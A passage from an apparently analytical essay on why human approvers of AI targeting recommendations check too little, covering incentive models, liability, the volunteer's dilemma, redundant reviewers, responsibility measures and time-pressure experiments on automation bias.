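Efficient effort is the level at which a little more effort would add exactly as much to the team's output as it costs the person making it. People will choose that level only if they receive the full value of what they add, so each member's pay must rise by one pound when output rises by one pound. In a team of three, total pay would then have to rise by three pounds, but it can rise by only one if the members divide all the output among themselves. So no rule that hands out exactly what the team produces can make efficient effort an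 equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour.

Border notes that this short argument covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly. A team might instead impose a sudden heavy fine whenever output falls below a target, but his full proof rules this out too. Suppose output falls slightly short because one member saved some effort. Since nobody knows who it was, each member's pay has to drop by enough to have deterred that member. For a team of n people, the total cut must be at least n times the smallest saving any member could have made by causing the shortfall. Near the efficient level, however, the lost output is worth only about as much as that one saving, which is too little to account for the total cut.

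The same arithmetic applies to losses. Suppose the vendor, the data maintainer and the approver can each prevent a different kind of error, and the figures in the table's first row apply to each kind. If they split every loss equally, each spends 9.5 minutes checking instead of 15, and 15% of errors get through instead of 5%. To bring each party back to 15 minutes, each would have to pay the whole loss, for a total of three times the harm. The amount beyond the harm would have to go to someone outside the chain, because anyone in the chain who received it would profit from mistakes.

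Holmstrom gives this outside role to a principal, such as the owner of a firm, who can run a scheme that does not balance the budget. In Border's version, each member receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. An army, for example, could withhold everyone's bonus after a strike on a civilian building. But a member who expects a colleague to fail has no reason to try, because the bonus is lost anyway. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, also shows that such a scheme does not generally work when people dislike risk. He finds that a "massacre" contract, which punishes everyone but one person after a bad result, can then achieve efficient effort in a wider range of cases than any other contract that balances the budget. A moral crumple zone is close to the opposite arrangement, because the blame falls on the approver, and if everyone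 knows this beforehand, the threat of punishment deters nobody else.

Holmstrom's problem depends on hidden effort, so evidence about effort can ease it. *How to share it out* (2017) derives a rule that balances the budget and still gives efficient effort, provided pay can depend on a statistic of the members' actions. A log of who opened the old record, and for how long, might serve as this statistic, but it would need to measure checking itself, since people can leave a record open without reading it.

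Under joint and several liability, a victim may collect the whole sum from any one of the liable parties, so each of them could face a share of 1. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) recommends this rule for harm by generative AI. In this study of mock jurors, about a third of participants put some blame on the AI system itself in at least one scenario, and some of that blame ended up with the user or the victim. Users usually have less money than the company that deploys the system, so victims may not recover what the law entitles them to. The study's argument that the rule would strengthen incentives is plausible for deployers, who would have to cover what a poor user cannot pay. But if the liable parties can recover money from one another afterwards, they are again dividing a fixed loss, and Holmstrom's problem returns.

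Liability is in any case unlikely to be shared equally. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, which places liability on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. Where several parties can each reduce it, any party that can't be held liable will invest too little in doing so. Under current rules, the supervisor who approves the last step can be held liable, but the designer of the retrieval layer that caused the error cannot. In the warehouse case, the vendor could show the date at almost no cost, but a contractor with legal immunity has s = 0 and, in this model, no reason to show it.

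Regulators who want to correct this have to expect the other parties to react. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between the maker of a general-purpose AI system and the specialists who adapt it, and finds that a weak safety requirement on the specialists alone can make the final product less safe. In one instance with three specialists, the requirement lowered safety in two of the three domains, possibly because the maker does less when the specialists must reach the required level anyway.

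*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) reaches a more favourable result about requirements on downstream firms. In its model, a requirement below what those firms would do anyway changes nothing, and a higher one never lowers the provider's investment. But when an audit forces the provider to invest more, the downstream firms invest less, possibly nothing. Neither of the two models includes an approver with a queue. In both, though, one party's care partly replaces another's, which is how the reviewer and the approver in the warehouse case see each other's work.

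### When the system is almost always right

A more accurate system also weakens the incentive to check. Write M as p × L, where p is the chance of an error and L is the harm. The approver misses a fraction cT/spL of the errors, so the fraction of all recommendations that are wrong and get through is

p × cT/spL = cT/sL

The error rate has cancelled out. With L = 1,000, c = 1 and sole liability, an approver facing a 10% error rate checks for 15 minutes, and 0.5% of recommendations end in an undetected error. If the vendor improves the system until only 2% of recommendations are wrong, the approver checks for 6.9 minutes and 0.5% still end in an undetected error. The improvement saves time, but it prevents no harm until the error rate falls below 0.5%, by which point the approver has stopped checking.

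Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, examine what an employer would have to pay to prevent this. A worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which the employer cannot see, and corrects an AI error with probability q(e). They prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the expected pay needed to sustain any given effort grows at least as fast as 1/p. More complicated rules based on correct results can at best slow this growth, and the expected pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero.

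In their simplest example, a worker who exerts effort e corrects an AI error with probability q(e) = e, effort costs e²/2, and the employer pays R for each correct result. Effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong, which happens with probability p, so the worker chooses e = pR. To have half the errors corrected, the employer must pay 5 per correct result when p is 10%, and 500 when p is 0.1%. Random spot checks don't help, because nearly all the results in the sample would have been correct without any effort.

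Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The employer makes the AI give a known wrong answer in a small fraction of tasks and pays a bonus for each one the worker corrects. If 5% of tasks are planted and the bonus is 10, a risk-neutral worker chooses e = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The expected bonus is then 0.25 per task, however accurate the AI is. Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or workers will learn to recognise them. In military targeting, they would also need a reliable safeguard after the approval step, because an approver who misses a planted error has approved an attack on the wrong building.

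Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had earlier found a version of this result, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational organisation may respond by delaying the better system, accepting its occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable one that keeps people alert. Predictable weaknesses at certain tasks help, because people then know where to look. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar finding from a model by Lu and Tomlin, in which managers may put less effort into forecasting demand once they have a prediction machine.

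### Waiting for someone else to check

Blame is not a fixed sum, so an army could try to avoid Holmstrom's problem by holding everyone in the chain fully to blame for a bad strike, but people may still leave the checking to each other. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) describes a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone, and links it to diffusion of responsibility among bystanders.

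Suppose that N people can each telephone the data maintainer about the warehouse. If at least one of them calls, all of them avoid a disaster, which is worth U to each. A call costs the caller K, which is less than U. Nobody knows what the others are doing. In the symmetric equilibrium, everyone stays silent with the same probability q, and each person is indifferent between calling and not calling:

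- Calling always gives U − K.
- Staying silent gives U unless the other N − 1 people are silent too, so it is worth U × (1 − q^(N−1)) on average.

Setting these equal gives q^(N−1) = K/U. Each person is therefore silent with probability (K/U)^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that nobody calls is

q^N = (K/U)^(N/(N−1))

A person alone would always call, because U is greater than K.

| People who could check | Chance that each one checks, K/U = 0.2 | Chance that nobody checks, K/U = 0.2 | Chance that nobody checks, K/U = 0.8 |
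|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 72% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 76% |

Time pressure raises K, because a telephone call to check one entry delays the thirty-nine others waiting. A single approver checks in both columns. With two approvers, the chance that nobody checks rises from 4% to 64% when K is four times as large.

*Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that a larger group makes inaction more likely even if only one of the volunteers has to do the work. A platform that asked who was willing to check and then picked one of them would therefore not remove the problem. Letting people see each other's work may not remove it either. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) analyses a version in which players observe each other and decide how long to wait, hoping that someone else will act first,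 while the delay makes everyone worse off. A reviewer and an approver who both see "record not yet checked" are in this position.

People volunteer more often than the equilibrium predicts. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gave the game to 328 students in Mannheim and analysed the 301 who understood the payoffs. With K/U = 0.5, the equilibrium predicted that 50% of students in pairs and 84% in groups of five would not volunteer. The actual shares were 39% and 72%. If people chose independently at the actual rates, nobody would volunteer in 15% of pairs and 19% of groups of five, whereas the equilibrium implies 25% and 42%. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, also found that individuals volunteer less often in larger groups. Experiments give much less support to the further prediction that larger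 groups more often end up with no volunteer.

Diekmann also tested unequal costs. In equilibrium, oddly, people with lower costs are less likely to volunteer. If one of three bystanders at a lake can swim, the non-swimmers should be more likely to jump in than the swimmer. When students with a cost of 10 faced a partner with a cost of 50, the theory predicted that half of them would refuse to volunteer, but only 5% did. Of the students with the high cost, 81% left the job to their partner. It was obvious to both who should act. An army could use this by making the check much easier for one person and telling everyone who that person is. A small advantage may not be enough. In groups of five, 70% of students with a cost of 40 still refused when everyone else's cost was 50.

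### When extra reviewers make things worse

An organisation that has let a mistake through often adds another reviewer. If one reviewer catches 70% of errors, 30% get through. Three reviewers who each catch 70% independently miss only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. But if each relaxes because of the other two and catches only 30%, together they miss 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The organisation then pays three reviewers and misses slightly more errors than it did with one. Three reviewers are better than the original one only if each still catches more than about 33%.

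In the checking-time model, extra reviewers help if they increase the total time spent checking, as long as their mistakes are independent. With T = 5, one reviewer needs six minutes to find 70% of errors, while three reviewers who find 30% each spend less than two minutes apiece, or 5.4 minutes in total.

Reviewers' errors are not independent when everyone reads the same wrong record. Suppose that, of 100 wrong entries, 60 contain a mistake that a careful reader can see and 40 are based on outdated records that look normal. One careful reviewer catches 42 of the 60 and misses 58 errors in total. Three careful reviewers miss about 42, nearly all of them from the outdated records. Adding more reviewers cannot reduce the total below 40 unless someone consults another source. The warehouse entry is one of the 40, so three signatures would only make the record look more trustworthy.

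The political scientist Scott Sagan described these dangers in 2004, when many experts were calling for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. His paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warns that more guards can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three mechanisms as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. The shared record is a common-mode error, and the three relaxed reviewers are shirking. Overcompensation would occur if the commander put more targets on the list because a second reviewer was checking them.

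Overcompensation alone would have to be large to cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Two independent reviewers who each catch 70% of errors together miss 9% instead of 30%, so the list would have to more than triple before more wrong entries got through. But a longer list leaves less time for each entry, so each reviewer would catch less than 70%. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it occurs among real guards or reviewers.

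### How much of the decision belongs to the approver

An approver may be the only person formally entitled to decide and still have little influence on what happens. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of that influence. It uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a variable X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x),

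H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

Let Z be the action that someone finally carries out. Let Y₁ to Yₘ be the data that the automated system collects, Yₐ its analysis, and Yₛ the action it selects. Douer and Meyer define the human's causal responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the action when we know everything about the automated side. The human's share is 0 if we can then predict the action perfectly, and 1 if knowing the automated side doesn't help us predict it at all. When an approver always has the last word, the action is their choice X. If the system supplies a single recommendation Y, the formula becomes H(X | Y) / H(X).

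Suppose that a system recommends approval for half of all entries and rejection for the other half, and that the approver follows 98% of each kind. The approver's choices are also evenly split, so H(X) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once we know the recommendation is

−0.98 × log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 × log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

The approver therefore keeps about 14% of the causal share. This is more than the 2% refusal rate because a rare refusal carries a lot of information. An approver who followed 90% of the recommendations would keep 47%.

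Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a simplified weapon system whose operator can always overrule it. The operator and the system observe different evidence, and each has its own sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other objects. The better the system is, the more a perfectly rational operator relies on it. Once the system's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the operator's share drops below 20%, and above three times it is close to zero. When the two are equally good, the share is between 40% and 60% if both are sensitive, and between 60% and 80% if neither is. The operator also keeps a larger share if they weigh mistakes very differently from the system's designers, because they then have reason to disagree with a good system.

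Their model does not include time, which they name as a subject for future work. One could add it through the operator's sensitivity. Suppose an approver is as good as the system at recognising a target when given twenty minutes, but half as good when given ninety seconds. The shorter deadline would reduce the approver's share to around 20%, though their authority has not changed. Leaving out time also means it makes no difference whether the operator has to approve an attack or merely has the chance to stop it. Under a short deadline the difference is large, because an operator who doesn't respond in time blocks an attack that needs approval but lets it proceed if they only had the chance to stop it.

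The approver's share depends heavily on which decisions we count. In the warehouse case, the model puts 40 of 300 candidates on the screen. Suppose the approver accepts 38 of them, and the model's scores don't predict which two the approver refuses. If we count only the 40, the approver's share is 100%, because the recommendation is always "approve" and so doesn't help predict the decision. If we also count the 260 candidates that never reached the screen, the share is about 7%. The second figure describes the approver's influence better, because the model made most of the selection.

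Several other things are missing from the measure:

- It ignores whether the decisions were right. An approver who tosses a coin has a share of 100%, while one who checks every entry thoroughly and agrees with an excellent system has almost none.
- It divides influence between one human and the automation. The data maintainer, the vendor and the model provider all disappear into the automated side.
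- It requires stable and known probabilities, so it fits poorly when a system or its users are still changing.
- It is an average over many cases and cannot settle who caused a particular strike.

Douer and Meyer mention an older measure, by Chockler and Halpern, that can be applied to a particular strike. It gives a person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made the difference. The approver could have stopped the warehouse strike alone, so N is 0 and their responsibility is 1. The two answers are compatible because the approver's refusal would have saved the people in the warehouse, even though approvers in that job have little effect on which buildings the army attacks.

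*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) is a worked demonstration of the measure, described in the paper as a first step and a proof of concept. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compares the calculated shares with people's behaviour and with how responsible they feel.

### What could make the predictions fail

The models predict that people will spend less time checking when their share of the loss falls or each minute becomes more valuable, and that they will stop checking entirely before either change becomes extreme. The models also predict that people will check better systems less, and that each person will take less care as a group grows. Experiments on two-person crews can test the last prediction directly.

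So far we have assumed that people care only about the consequences for themselves. An approver with a professional conscience also cares about deaths that nobody would punish them for. Suppose that, in the checking-time model, this concern has the same effect as bearing another 30% of the loss. In the worst row of the table, with s = 0.2 and c = 4, the approver then checks for 4.6 minutes and finds 60% of errors instead of none. But conscience makes little difference when the approver has only ninety seconds, because they can't check for longer even if they want to.

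The approver also has to know how often the system is wrong. After seeing several hundred correct entries in a row, someone may believe the error rate is 2% when it is really 10%. If they alone were liable and under little time pressure, they would check for 6.9 minutes and find 75% of errors, when they should check for 15 minutes and find 95%. Someone who has recently approved a bad strike may overestimate the error rate and check too much. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* treats such misjudgments of AI ability as one reason a better system may not lead to better joint results.

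Finally, the volunteer's dilemma assumes that people cannot agree on who will act. A reviewer and an approver who have worked together for a year can agree in one conversation, but a data maintainer and an approver who have never met would need someone else to decide for them. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024) studies when declaring one person responsible solves a free-rider problem. In the warehouse army, that person would be someone who can find out how old the record is and has the time to do so.

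## Experiments on checking AI recommendations under time pressure

The checking-time model predicts that approvers who are short of time will check less and let more mistakes through. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by giving people a task, a computer's advice and a deadline, and counting how often they follow wrong advice. Most participants are members of the public who are paid a few dollars to take part online. A 2026 experiment is unusual because its participants were experts doing a task from their own work.

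### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked without AI, and at least two weeks later they saw the same images again with an AI model's estimate. In each round they did ten images without a time limit and ten with a 10-second countdown. The researchers used a real model, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest.

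These estimates matter because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and a sample with fewer can produce a false negative. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%. The experts made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 38 of them, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI made the same mistake as the AI. In another 29, the AI's advice corrected an expert's mistake. By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, although it reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

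Wrong advice led participants to abandon a correct judgment in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. The resulting errors averaged 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, but each average comes from only 19 cases, which vary so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also acknowledge that they may have had too few cases to detect a difference in how often participants abandoned correct judgments.

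Reliance on the AI did increase. For each image, let I be the expert's estimate when working alone, A the AI's estimate, and F the expert's estimate with the AI's help. The researchers measured reliance as

R = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Reliance (R) measures how far an expert moves from their first estimate toward the AI's. It is 0 for an expert who repeats the first estimate and 1 for an expert who adopts the AI's. An expert who said 20% alone, saw the AI's 40% and settled on 30% has a reliance of 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference. Averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, so moving halfway is not excessive in itself.

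This measure can mistake ordinary inconsistency for reliance on the AI, because people rarely give the same estimate twice. If an expert says 20% in the first round, ignores the AI's 40% in the second, and happens to say 25%, the formula gives a reliance of 0.25. People in a hurry probably give less consistent estimates, so some of the increase from 0.48 to 0.54 may be noise. Some of the 38 overturned judgments could also be ordinary changes of mind. A group that did both rounds without the AI would have shown how many such changes to expect.

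More experienced experts relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when using it relied on it more. As a group, the experts were more confident with the AI's help than without it. If an organisation asks its approvers how confident they are, those who check least may therefore report the most confidence.

The researchers doubt that a countdown resembles the time pressure in a pathologist's normal work, which comes from the number of samples waiting. The two could affect checking differently, because a pathologist with a queue can hurry through easy cases to save time for a difficult one, while a countdown allows ten seconds for every image. The pressure of a queue also lasts all day, much longer than it takes to check ten images.

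### Alien patients and passport photographs

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect in a game about treating sick aliens. Players read a set of rules and a list of symptoms, then chose a medicine. Unlike the warehouse approver, they had all the information they needed on the screen and could always find the right answer if they took long enough. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some players saw a clock that allowed 60 seconds for each alien and turned red when the time ran out, but they could keep working after that.

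In the larger of two experiments, 316 people played for 20 minutes, with or without the clock. When the advice appeared together with the puzzle, players accepted 41% of wrong or inferior recommendations without the clock and 59% with it. Players with the clock also spent less time on each puzzle, 41 seconds instead of 76. Their average score was only slightly lower, at 0.74 instead of 0.77, perhaps because an inferior medicine still earned half a point. Among players who had no AI, the clock lowered the average from 0.66 to 0.51. Time pressure therefore made players worse at rejecting bad advice, but it lowered their scores less when they had the AI.

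The other experiment, with 159 people, found no significant change in how often players accepted bad advice that appeared with the puzzle (51% without the clock and 56% with it). Each player alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clock, and those who had worked against the clock kept up their pace after it disappeared. If approvers behave the same way, they may not return to careful checking in a quiet hour after a busy morning. Because the faster pace can carry over, experiments that test the same people with and without a deadline, as the pathology experiment did, may also underestimate the deadline's effect.

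In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 members of the public to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, a decision also made at passport control. Participants saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system, and gave a final answer. The system was correct on 92.3% of the pairs, and participants knew this.

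Participants changed their answer on 17.7% of the pairs of faces when they had 2 seconds to look, compared with 14.8% when they had 10 seconds. Much of this increase can be explained by justified corrections, because people who only glimpse two faces make more mistakes and so disagree with an accurate system more often. The system's help also improved accuracy most when participants had the least time.

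The results are less clear for cases where the system was wrong. Its advice reduced the share of correct answers by 44% after a 2-second look, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10 seconds, but the differences between these viewing times were not statistically significant. The system made only two mistakes in each condition, so each participant had only two chances to catch one. An experiment needs many errors to show reliably whether time pressure makes people miss more of them, but a system that makes many errors no longer resembles the accurate ones people use.

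### Why some deadlines increase reliance and others reduce it

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people relied less on an AI when they had less time to consider its suggestion. Participants solved spatial problems and estimated quantities, first alone and then with the AI's suggestion, with the time for each step limited separately. Less time for the first step had no consistent effect across the two tasks.

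These findings are compatible because people tend to keep whichever answer they already have when time runs out. That will be their own answer if they gave one first and had no time to consider the advice, or the advice itself if they saw it first and had no time to form a view.

| Experiment | When people saw the advice | What the deadline shortened | Reliance under time pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
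| *Stuck on Suggestions* | With the image | The whole assessment | Higher (0.48 to 0.54) |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | With the puzzle | The whole decision | Higher (accepted 59% of bad advice instead of 41%) |
| Swaroop and colleagues, own answer first | After a first answer | Both steps | Slightly higher (44% instead of 36%) |
| Hua and colleagues | After a first answer | The first look only | More changes of answer (17.7% instead of 14.8%) |
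| Cao and colleagues | After a first answer | The time to weigh the advice | Lower |

The face-matching experiment fits this explanation because the deadline weakened people's own answers but left them unlimited time to consider the system's verdict. But the explanation was formed after the results were known, and the five rows differ in their tasks, participants and measures. A better test would vary the order of the steps and the length of each within a single task.

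If the explanation is right, the warehouse approver is in the worst position, because they see the ranking before they know anything about the building. Under a deadline, they then have no time to form their own view and compare it with the recommendation.

In a luggage-screening experiment, Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image of a bag. Some worked alone, and others had help from a system with high or low reliability. The shorter time reduced accuracy for people who worked alone. It also reduced accuracy for people who had help if the advice came before they inspected the bag, but not if it came after. Hua and colleagues (2025) found much the same with pairs of faces. After seeing the system's verdict, people who had looked for 2 seconds were right on 77.6% of the pairs, compared with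 79.8% for people who had looked for 10 seconds.

Some of the disagreement in this literature also comes from using "reliance" for different behaviours, such as searching less, asking for help more often, changing an answer, or accepting a wrong one. Someone who asks for help more often may still check every answer. In Rieger and Manzey's (2022) *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people doing a medical search task searched the images less when they were under time pressure and had automated help. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, people matched missiles to missions in a simulation of missile-strike planning. They called on the automation significantly more often when time was short, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly.

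### When following the system is the better choice

Following the system more often can improve accuracy. Participants in the face-matching experiment were right on 65% of the pairs when working alone and 79% with the system's help. If they had copied the system every time, they would have been right on 92%. They did worse than that because they overruled correct verdicts more often than they caught wrong ones.

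In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, an older experiment, participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. Time pressure made them depend on the aid more, which improved the joint result when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, an aid did not improve accuracy on average. People gave the right answer for 88.3% of bags without it and 86.3% with it. Time pressure had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, mostly because people missed more of the dangerous objects.

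Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people checking facts gave too little weight to an AI's predictions when the AI was confident, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment and less because they distrusted the AI. The best policy in the study lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and gives people the uncertain ones, together with the AI's prediction. Showing people the AI's predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way.

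That policy would save an approver a great deal of time, but it depends on the AI reporting low confidence in the cases that need checking. It would probably fail for the warehouse. The model could well have labeled it a fuel depot with high confidence, and then no person would have looked at entry fourteen.

More generally, average accuracy doesn't show whether approvers catch the system's mistakes. An approver who always copied the face-recognition system would have been more accurate than nearly everyone in the experiment, but would never have caught an error. Such an approver succeeds if sign-off is meant to increase the number of correct decisions, but contributes nothing if it is meant to stop the system's mistakes. Organisations tend to want both, and the experiments suggest that under time pressure the number of correct decisions can rise while approvers get worse at stopping the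 system's mistakes.

### Experts with a reason to check

Most of these participants had little reason to check carefully. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, argue that this explains much of the disagreement over automation bias. In their review, nine studies found evidence of it, and the four that did not had all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work.

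Among the studies that found bias, Ziadeh and Knoche count five that used online crowd workers, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with medical knowledge on tasks unlike their work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Three tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. These groups add up to ten studies instead of nine, so the exact counts are unreliable. The studies also differed in several ways at once. Most of those that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something present, and people may rely on advice more when a task is hard. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, for example, an automated aid influenced people more when the shapes they had to classify were difficult.

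The 2026 pathology experiment partly tests this idea, because its participants were experts doing a routine task. They switched to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 estimates, so they were not especially credulous. But 38 of those switches made the estimate worse, which suggests that expertise reduces the problem without removing it. The experts also knew that no patient depended on their answers.

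Expertise may matter less than what people gain by checking. Crowd workers usually earn more by finishing more tasks, which gives them a reason to accept plausible answers without checking. Approvers whose superiors count sign-offs per hour have the same reason, whatever their training. Armies and hospitals therefore should not assume that the weaker effects among experts apply to their staff, unless those staff can take their time without being penalized.

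Small differences in effort can have a similar influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on annotations with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Approval screens often build in this difference in effort. If approving the warehouse takes one click and refusing it opens a form, the platform vendor has made approval the easier choice, especially as the queue grows.

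### Remedies and what they cost in time

#### Judging before seeing the advice

The alien game experiment tested this remedy directly. Under time pressure, players who gave their own answer first accepted 44% of the bad recommendations, compared with 59% among those who saw the advice at once. Answering first took 14 more seconds per puzzle, about a third longer, so these players solved fewer puzzles in 20 minutes. The two groups' scores were nearly the same (0.76 and 0.74). Without time pressure, the two methods took almost the same time, and how often players accepted bad advice did not differ significantly.

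In *Who Goes First?* (2022), participants looked for findings in X-rays, and some had to give a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Swaroop and colleagues report that these participants spent about as long on the task as the others. They also say that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay too little attention to advice that would have corrected it.

This remedy would be awkward to apply to the warehouse. If it also took a third more time there, the approver would get through about thirty entries an hour instead of forty. A larger difficulty is that the queue itself is the advice, because it contains only buildings the model ranked highly. To make approvers judge for themselves, the army would have to hide the scores and mix in buildings the model had rejected, which would make the queue even longer.

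Swaroop and colleagues suggest selectively asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice. Players who accepted bad advice more often in the first half of the game tended to do so in the second half too, so the software could identify who needs to slow down. The half of players who accepted the most bad advice averaged 70% on hard puzzles when they answered first, compared with 55% when they saw the advice at once. The other half scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice at once. This analysis was exploratory. A real system would also need to identify the hard cases, and the warehouse entry looked like an easy one.

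#### Making people accountable beforehand

The classic experiments on accountability used simulated flying tasks with automated aids much simpler than today's AI. In 2000 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people made fewer errors of omission and commission if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. It therefore matters what approvers are accountable for. If they must explain every delay rather than every wrong approval, they have a reason to approve without checking the record.

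The instruction takes no time, but it can prevent mistakes only if people check more or pay closer attention, and extra checks take time. In the warehouse case, an approver who fears an inquiry still has no time for a proper check. Accountability could lead them to refuse entries they cannot check, which would slow the commander down, or to write notes to protect themselves later. Accountability is more likely to improve checking if the approver also has the right to take longer.

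#### Adding a second person

In a study published the same year, Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues also compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely as individuals to make errors of omission and commission. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission.

We would expect this from the volunteer's dilemma, but it doesn't prove that the crew members left the checking to each other. They may have made the same mistakes because they were both looking at the same displays. Separate duties might keep crew members from relying on each other to check, and a separate source of information might reduce mistakes caused by sharing displays.

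A second approver adds an hour of work for each hour of the queue. Instead of having both approvers check the whole list, the army could give each of them half, which would double the time for each entry to three minutes and make clear who was supposed to check it. According to the checking-time model, both arrangements find 45% of errors if approvers who share the list work independently. If they relax or make the same mistakes, as the crew experiment suggests they might, dividing the list would find more errors.

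#### Requiring reasons

Requiring a written reason, like requiring people to judge first, may help them notice that they don't have much of an explanation for their decision. But thirty seconds of writing would take up a third of the approver's ninety seconds and leave less time to look for evidence. The approver could also copy the system's explanation into the box. It would be more useful to ask for something the recommendation doesn't contain, such as the date of the latest independent confirmation that the building is a depot, because the approver would have to open the record to answer. If the army requires reasons only for refusals, it adds to the effort of disagreeing, which made people correct fewer mistakes in the annotation experiment.

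### What a laboratory leaves out

Participants' decisions in these experiments could not kill anyone. Lethal stakes might make approvers more careful than participants treating imaginary aliens, but they can also make them less careful. If an approver believes a missile launcher will kill soldiers on their own side unless someone destroys it today, every minute of checking seems dangerous. We therefore cannot tell from these experiments whether real approvers check more or less than the participants did.

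The experiments also leave out rank. Participants could reject the computer's advice without offending anyone, but an approver who rejects entry fourteen contradicts the reviewer who passed it and delays a commander who wants the target. A junior officer might find this difficult even with plenty of time. But an officer with long experience of commanders may be better at resisting pressure from them than an online volunteer.

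Fatigue builds up over much longer periods than these experiments lasted. The face-matching task took about 22 minutes on average, and a typical session of the alien game took less than 40, so neither can show how people check recommendations near the end of a twelve-hour night shift. Liability is equally hard to reproduce. The best player in each group of the alien game won a $3 bonus, and no player risked a court martial or a lawsuit for performing badly. The prospect of punishment could improve checking, as a mild form of it did in the accountability experiment, but it could also encourage people to do whatever looks easiest to defend afterwards, which may be to approve the system's recommendation rather than overrule it.

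Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in many working systems. The face-recognition system was wrong about one pair in thirteen, and its users knew this in advance. The AI in the alien game gave a wrong or inferior answer two times in five. In a working system, an approver may see hundreds of correct recommendations before a wrong one appears. If the argument about incentives in accurate systems is right, they will have stopped checking by then. They may also never find out that the recommendation was wrong. A failed treatment can reveal a pathologist's mistake, but the approver of the warehouse strike would learn about the food distributor only if somebody investigated the ruins and reported back.

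## Experiments and surveys on who feels responsible and who is blamed

Two people watching the same displays miss as many of an automated system's mistakes as one person does, possibly because each feels less responsible for catching them. Psychologists have studied this diffusion of responsibility since the 1960s, beginning with experiments on students who believed they could hear someone having a seizure.

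### The seizure experiment

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) tried to explain why at least 38 people, according to the New York Times, had witnessed a murder in New York without helping. They suspected that the witnesses held back because each knew others were watching too, whereas commentators had blamed apathy.

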